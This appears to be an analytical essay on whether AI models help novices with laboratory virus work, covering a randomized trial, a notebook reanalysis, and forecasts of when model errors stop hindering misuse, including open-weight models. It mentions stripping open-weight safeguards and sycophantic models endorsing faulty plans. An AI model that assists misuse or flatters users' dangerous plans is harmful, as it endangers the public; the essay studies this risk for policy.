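A laboratory trial also captures only one point in time, but it includes the people using the AI. The research group Active Site ran the Cambridge trial from late June to late August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Hong and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

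Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of making a virus. The organisers gave them goals without instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from, and the team registered its main measure of success before work began.

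The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The models may still have refused some requests, but the main obstacles were probably the models' limited abilities and the participants' inexperience. Claude Opus 4 was available from the first day and GPT-5 from 7 August, so the trial included two of the four models the companies had designated.

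| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task with the clearest gain | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core sequence was the main measure, and the groups differed on it by one person, which could easily be chance. On the task with the clearest gain, the difference was just short of statistically significant among all participants and was significant among those with good attendance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

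Because so few people finished, the team afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks. It estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate decrease to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some gain was 85.5%. This is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance, though other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

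The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that establishing a smaller one would take more participants.

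Other published trials don't fill the gap. Hong and colleagues found that most of them tested planning or finding information, as OpenAI's GPT-4 study did. The few hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only a short period.

### What held the novices back

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. This would help explain why participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and why people who used the models more heavily did no better on the task with the clearest gain.

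The conversations with the models suggest that errors mattered too. Participants got usable step-by-step guidance for one routine task but struggled with another, which required the models to analyse technical data and recommend specific materials. The models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

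Trust in the models did not grow, contrary to OpenAI's 2023 prediction. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The novices may have learned from eight weeks of failed experiments that the models made mistakes, but they didn't learn which answers were wrong.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a closer study of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks, which changes the balance between the two explanations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026) examines a planning step that needs no manual skill because it can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI-group participants who reached this step as making the right choice. Only 12 of them went on to succeed at the task,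 which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle.

In the notebooks, however, the researchers found that many participants had requested several options, only one of them right, and then used a wrong one. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 worked from a wrong choice, and another four combined the right choice with an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded.

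| People counted as having a workable plan | Of whom succeeded | Success rate in the hands-on part |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (original analysis) | 12 | 21% |
| 29 (from the notebooks) | 12 | 41% |

Just over half of the 60 therefore failed before their manual skill could affect the result. If the models had given everyone a workable plan, and 41% had then carried it out, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, because participants who ended up with a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The estimate also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence, and success at another was rare as well.

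Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly phrased requests. The second improvement may matter as much as the first for novices, who don't know how to phrase a technical question. But the report compares the advice models give, not what people achieve with it, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that such a trial could find greater uplift, and their analysis gives a reason to think so, but the size of the gain is a guess until someone runs one.

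### How a precaution and a null result can both be right

The 2025 designations and the trial are compatible because they address different questions. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed that AI models help novices, and the data didn't, because the interval included 1. The companies had to ask whether they could rule out the models helping enough to matter, which can't be done with an interval that reaches 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't establish that fears about biology were exaggerated, though commentators have used it to argue this.

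Nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The groups were almost the same size, so if the models made no difference, each completion was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of this split is about 25%. If the models doubled the odds of success, about two thirds of completions should come from the AI group, and the chance of this split is about 10%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at about 30%. The trial is evidence for "no effect", but 30% is still far above the 2% that justified safeguards in the earlier example.

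The policies don't specify whether a doubling would cross a threshold. OpenAI's definition uses the word "meaningfully" and Google's uses "significantly" and "substantial", but neither gives a number. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no agreement on what meaningful uplift for a novice would be. Doubling a 6% chance of completing part of the work, in a laboratory that someone else has equipped, may increase the danger to the public only slightly. Without an agreed number, a company can defend almost any interpretation of the same trial.

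The trial and the companies' decisions also concern different people. The trial's participants were paid by the hour, worked alone for eight weeks and used the models only during sessions. OpenAI's specialists worried about someone with resources and persistence, and the companies have to consider the most dangerous user they might have. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a working laboratory and materials, and didn't have to combine their results into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their estimate as a measure of the worst case.

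The trials and the designations also cover different periods. A trial measures the models that existed when it ran, and the Cambridge results appeared six months after the last session. A designation has to cover a product for as long as it is on sale, including any improvements users find themselves. OpenAI applied the designation to GPT-5 mainly with later models in mind.

### What this implies for the barrier

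In the laboratory, the accidental barrier created by model errors still hindered novices using mid-2025 models. The expert panels and the transcripts support this independently. OpenAI's specialists predicted that models would get details wrong in damaging ways, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found such details in the notebooks. The trial's headline result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would probably have been the same whether errors or lack of manual skill had stopped people.

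How long the protection lasts depends on how much of it comes from wrong advice and how much from a lack of tacit manual skill. Better models can correct wrong advice, and for the planning step they seem to have done so within about a year. They do less about manual skill, although the 41% figure suggests that even complete novices could acquire some of it within eight weeks, in a well-equipped laboratory and on one task. The transcripts suggest that both contributed to the trial's low success rates, so the protection will probably outlast the next model, but not last as long as it would if manual skill were the only obstacle.

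The barrier also protected less against people with training, whom OpenAI's specialists expected to gain most. The 2025 thresholds concerned novices and people with few resources, and the Cambridge trial tested only novices, so neither provides much evidence of how much errors still slow skilled people down.

Safeguards have largely replaced errors as the main limit on misuse of models that companies keep on their own servers. Open-weight models lack this protection. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found that their abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A precautionary designation therefore has little effect on such models. RAND's recommended strategy adds obstacles outside the model, such as screening orders for genetic material, monitoring for early signs of misuse, and tracing attacks to their source.

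## Estimating when the barrier stops protecting

Nobody appears to count how often would-be misusers fail because a model misled them, so any date for the end of the accidental barrier rests on indirect evidence. Forecasters can extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, look at how long earlier weaknesses of language models lasted, ask experts, or estimate when open-weight models will catch up with closed ones. Estimates range from early 2027 to the 2030s, depending on the method and inputs.

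### Extending the trend in task length

An extrapolation needs a bar to aim at. Suppose the barrier ends, for some long software project, when a model can finish tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours and succeed 80% of the time. The bar is only illustrative. An attacker who can check results needs less, as the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026 showed, and a novice with a single chance may need much more. If a model's 80% time horizon is H hours and doubles every D months, it reaches 40 hours after

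D × log₂(40/H) months.

On METR's software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in March 2026, which leaves 3.3 doublings to go. Estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of two. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024, while Faisal reports 3.6 months from the November 2026 update.

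GPT-6 Astra is a more recent starting point. Its 50% horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours. Its 80% horizon would be ten hours if the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon were 0.25, the highest consistent with METR's figures for Mythos Preview, and 3.6 hours if the ratio were 0.09, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam's figures for everyday research work at AI companies are far lower, at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

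| Starting point | 80% horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, March 2026 | 4 hours | 3.3 | March 2027 | early 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a ratio of 0.25, September 2026 | 10 hours | 2.0 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a ratio of 0.09, September 2026 | 3.6 hours | 3.5 | autumn 2027 | autumn 2028 |
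| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 7.2 | end of 2028 | end of 2030 |
| Google's research tasks, September 2026 | 9 minutes | 8.1 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |

The choice of tasks affects the estimated date more than measurement errors do. Starting from OpenAI's research tasks instead of METR's benchmark moves the date by nearly two years at the fast rate and nearly three at the slow one. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people it timed were unusually fast or slow. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by only four to eight months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, which would bring the date forward by a month or two.

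Part of the gap between the two sets of tasks exists because METR times newcomers. If a specialist is ten times faster, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an OpenAI researcher only four hours. OpenAI's agents would need 3.9 more doublings to reach four hours, which would move the dates to the end of 2027 and early 2029. If OpenAI's tasks have the same flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's, going from 16 minutes to 30 should also need little improvement. That could bring the dates forward another three to six months.

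By contrast, the curves drawn earlier through OpenAI's published success rates put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March 2026 and 16 in October. At that pace, it would take more than a decade to reach 40 hours. But the 50% horizon on the same curves doubled about every five months, and if the 80% horizon began to grow as fast, it would reach 40 hours in late 2029. We can't tell from seven months of one company's data which pace will last.

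A novice may also need a success rate above 80%. On a curve fitted to Mythos Preview's two horizons, the 95% horizon is at most about a fifth of the 80% horizon. A novice who needed 95% would therefore wait at least another eight months at the fast rate, or 16 months at the slow one.

All of these dates concern software and research tasks that nobody is trying to stop. They are probably too early for attacks on defended networks, where a mistake can alert someone, and too late for misuse that tolerates many failures, such as mass propaganda. They give almost no information about laboratory work. METR looked for similar trends in fields outside software, such as self-driving and computer use, but warned that much of that data was less robust.

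### Whether progress is speeding up

Every date in the table assumes a constant doubling time, which a METR report released on 5 November 2026 gives reason to doubt. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models were helping with the research.

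Zvi quotes METR's main findings. METR wouldn't have been surprised if AI progress in October 2026 were either 1.3 or three times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. It saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adds METR's best guess that AI help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. She also reports that Anthropic accepts, in its filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold of making two years' progress in one.

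Taken at face value, a doubled pace means a doubling time of about 1.8 months, shorter than the 3.6-month column assumes, because METR's horizons were already doubling every three to four months during much of the comparison period. At that rate, OpenAI's research agents would reach a 40-hour horizon in late 2027 instead of at the end of 2028.

The same assumption fails on METR's own tasks. It implies that the 80% horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's four hours in March 2026 to 40 hours by September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, so its 80% horizon must have been shorter. Public models' horizons therefore don't show the full speed-up. Unreleased models' horizons might, since METR's evidence included three internal Anthropic models that outperformed any public model.

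Toby Ord raises the strongest objection to the figure, which is that Mythos came out of a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Luisa Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times, which would put OpenAI's agents at 40 hours in spring 2028. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's gain also looks smaller against its rivals than against its own past, so some of it may be catching up.

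METR's defenders reply that the scores were not its main evidence. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, called the material proprietary. Mother Jones notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

For the accidental barrier, the interviews matter as much as the headline figure. Anthropic's staff told METR that research had sped up mainly because AI assisted people, with fully autonomous work contributing less. One described giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which ones worked. These users can recognise a good result and discard the bad ones with little effort. Their experience suggests that a skilled person can gain a great deal from a model that often fails, but it provides no evidence about someone who can't tell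 which of the ten ideas worked.

Faster progress also makes other evidence outdated sooner. The Cambridge laboratory trial appeared six months after its last session. Over six months, time horizons grow about threefold if they double every 3.6 months and tenfold if they double every 1.8.

### How long published weaknesses have lasted

Model errors are one kind of language model weakness, so another way to forecast is to ask how long such weaknesses usually last after someone describes them. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague took 50 widely cited behaviours that researchers had reported between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian article by Vladimir Gubailovsky from November 2026, reports that nearly half of the behaviours had practically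 vanished, after about 16 months on average.

The 16 months are easy to misread as the life expectancy of any flaw. According to a caption in the same article, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. If flaws disappeared at a constant rate and lasted 16 months on average, only about 22% would remain after two years. The average therefore probably covers only the behaviours that disappeared, which leaves out the most stubborn ones. (The caption belongs to a chart credited to Claude Opus 5.5, so the 60% deserves some caution too.)

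If weaknesses disappear at a constant rate and 60% remain after two years, their half-life is about two years and nine months. A weakness that researchers describe today would then have a 23% chance of being gone in a year, 54% in three years and 72% in five. This decline is much slower than the 16-month figure implies.

Some flaws lasted much longer than others. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within six weeks after the finding was published, but they kept describing Black women as "resilient" for more than three years. The newest models have almost stopped citing papers that don't exist. This agrees with the HalluHard results, where web search removed most bad sources but left many claims that the sources didn't support.

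Three weaknesses got worse, including sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic model could make the barrier last longer for novices, because it would approve a faulty plan that an honest adviser would reject.

Several features of the sample limit its use for forecasting. Researchers picked behaviours that many papers had cited, and developers may fix well-known flaws first, perhaps by training on the published examples. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may still make similar mistakes elsewhere. Some of the behaviours had been public for only about a year, so more may still disappear.

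The accidental barrier also consists of several weaknesses. Suppose a project fails if any one of three flaws survives, and the flaws disappear independently at the rate above. The chance that all three are gone would be about 6% after two years, 15% after three and 37% after five. Developers often fix several flaws with one new model, which would raise these figures. Still, the last remaining weakness can protect against misuse long after most of the others have gone.

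### What forecasters got wrong

Experts can weigh evidence that trends and base rates leave out. The best-known survey on AI and biology, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025), polled 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. If models also had safeguards and orders for genetic material were screened, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

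Most of the specialists expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025.

Forecasts of software ability have also been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits her January 2026 prediction that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, she thought the forecast was much too low. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is at the top of her range. AISI didn't expect any 2026 model to solve its hardest cyber range. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

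Moving expert dates earlier is not always right, because forecasts of what happens when people use the models have overestimated the results. Outside forecasters expected 27% of the AI group in the Cambridge trial to complete the core sequence, and 5.2% did. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the length of real research tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100.

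Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate test scores and overestimate some practical results. The end of the accidental barrier is a practical result, so an early capability date is weak evidence that the barrier will end early. For example, specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey linked a fivefold increase in risk to a particular test score. Models reached that score months before a trial in which novices using those models did no better at the main task than novices without them.

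The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the annual review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030, and gives no date. That range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it includes almost every row of the table above.

METR's November report led several researchers to shorten their forecasts sharply. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very many people within six months. Mother Jones calls such near-term predictions outliers even in the small community that worries most about AI takeover, where most people expect extreme risks to be a few years away. These forecasts mostly concern AI systems acting on their own, and few of the forecasters address the narrower question of how likely an attacker is to succeed with an unreliable model.

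### When open-weight models catch up

Forecast dates for frontier models apply to products with safeguards. Users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, so those models need a separate forecast, which depends on how far they trail closed models.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, which compares general ability, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese models include most of the leading open-weight ones. If we add AISI's lag to the dates in the first row of the table, open-weight models would reach the 40-hour bar between July and October 2027 at the fast rate, and between June and September 2028 at the slow one. Starting from OpenAI's research tasks, the dates would be mid-2029 at the fast rate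 and mid-2031 at the slow one.

The latest comparison suggests a longer wait. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on its general index had grown from three points to 12. That gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model.

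Part of the change comes from the index itself, which now relies mainly on private tests or tests with hidden answers. Open-weight models may have done better on the old version because their developers had tuned them to public benchmarks. If so, earlier estimates of the lag were too short, and attackers who use these models would meet more errors than the old scores suggested.

The gap was also much wider on long technical work. Terminal-Bench-Science gives agents research tasks and counts a task as passed only if all its tests pass. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of these tasks and the best open-weight model 13%. On coding tasks, the same open-weight model scored 28% and the leader 46%. Even small error rates greatly lower scores on all-or-nothing tasks because errors compound, so open-weight models may lag further on work where errors do the most to prevent misuse.

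Index points don't convert directly into months. If closed models are improving at an increasing rate, an open-weight model that stays six months behind them will trail by more points each year. The growing gap is therefore compatible with AISI's estimate. However, a forecaster who used four months for a long autonomous project would be applying the most pessimistic value from a different kind of task.

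### Three positions on how long the barrier lasts

People who have seen the same evidence disagree about the barrier partly because they have different users in mind. Each position below has a strong case, and some measurement could prove it wrong.

#### The barrier is already failing

This view bases its estimate on what attackers have done. By 2026, the lone activist and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters had broken into real organisations with models weaker than GPT-6 Astra. They could check results or try another target, so the barrier stopped protecting against them once a failed attempt set them back little. An 80% horizon of 40 hours would therefore be the wrong threshold for attackers like these.

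Supporters can also point to how quickly models' errors are being fixed. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in the Cambridge trial, and developers had already stopped relying on errors as a protection in 2025. Test performance has improved faster than almost every forecast. If METR is right about Anthropic, waiting for conclusive evidence that the barrier has failed means acting at least one model generation late.

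The evidence that model errors are becoming less of an obstacle is stronger for people who can judge a model's output than for people who can't. A laboratory or security exercise could test the claim for untrained people by randomly assigning them either autumn 2026 models or only the internet. If the model users outperformed the internet-only group by no more than the Cambridge novices did in 2025, the barrier would still be stopping them. AI companies could also publish how often a model's claims proved false in the attacks they investigated. A steep fall in that rate since GTG-1002 would support the claim, and a steady rate would undermine it.

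#### Reliability lags capability, so the barrier will last

The case for a long-lasting barrier rests on the gap between what models can do and what they can do reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that overall reliability hardly improved even as newer models became much more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the length of tasks it could complete with 50% success, but at 80% success it did about as well as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The same pattern appears in OpenAI's data on everyday research.

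TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, even when the users are among the most experienced in the world. A novice would not know that anything needed correcting. On this view, the last few per cent of errors are the hardest to remove, and they are the ones that stop a person who can't check the work.

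A lag alone does not make the barrier last, however. The delay between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview was only about seven months. For the barrier to last, the delay has to grow or the highest success rates have to stop improving.

Time horizons could show fairly soon whether reliability is falling further behind capability. Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. If some model has an 80% horizon of 16 hours by spring 2027, reliability trails capability by about a year or less. If none does by the end of 2027, the delay is growing. Repeating the reliability study on the models of autumn 2026 would be a second test, especially if it measured whether agents had become better at predicting their own failures. Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason to choose these tests in advance.

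#### Errors were never the main obstacle

The remaining position is that people overrate the importance of model errors because they overrate the importance of information. A weapon also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, which even a perfect answer doesn't supply. In the Cambridge trial, access to the best models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many people completed the core sequence.

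If this is right, the end of the accidental barrier will be hard to notice in biology, since few attempts were failing because of wrong answers. It also implies that governments should focus on materials, equipment and detection, whatever happens to AI error rates.

The position fits physical misuse far better than digital misuse, where a model can do most of the hands-on work. Even in the laboratory, faulty plans stopped many novices before manual skill could matter, according to the trial's notebooks.

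A trial could separate the two explanations by comparing people with the internet, people with a current model, and a third group given advice that specialists had already checked, all on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the checked advice barely raised success, errors were not the main obstacle. On the Cambridge figures, checked advice could have raised the number who succeeded at one task from 12 to about 25 of 60. A trial with 60 people per group would detect a difference that large about three times in four.
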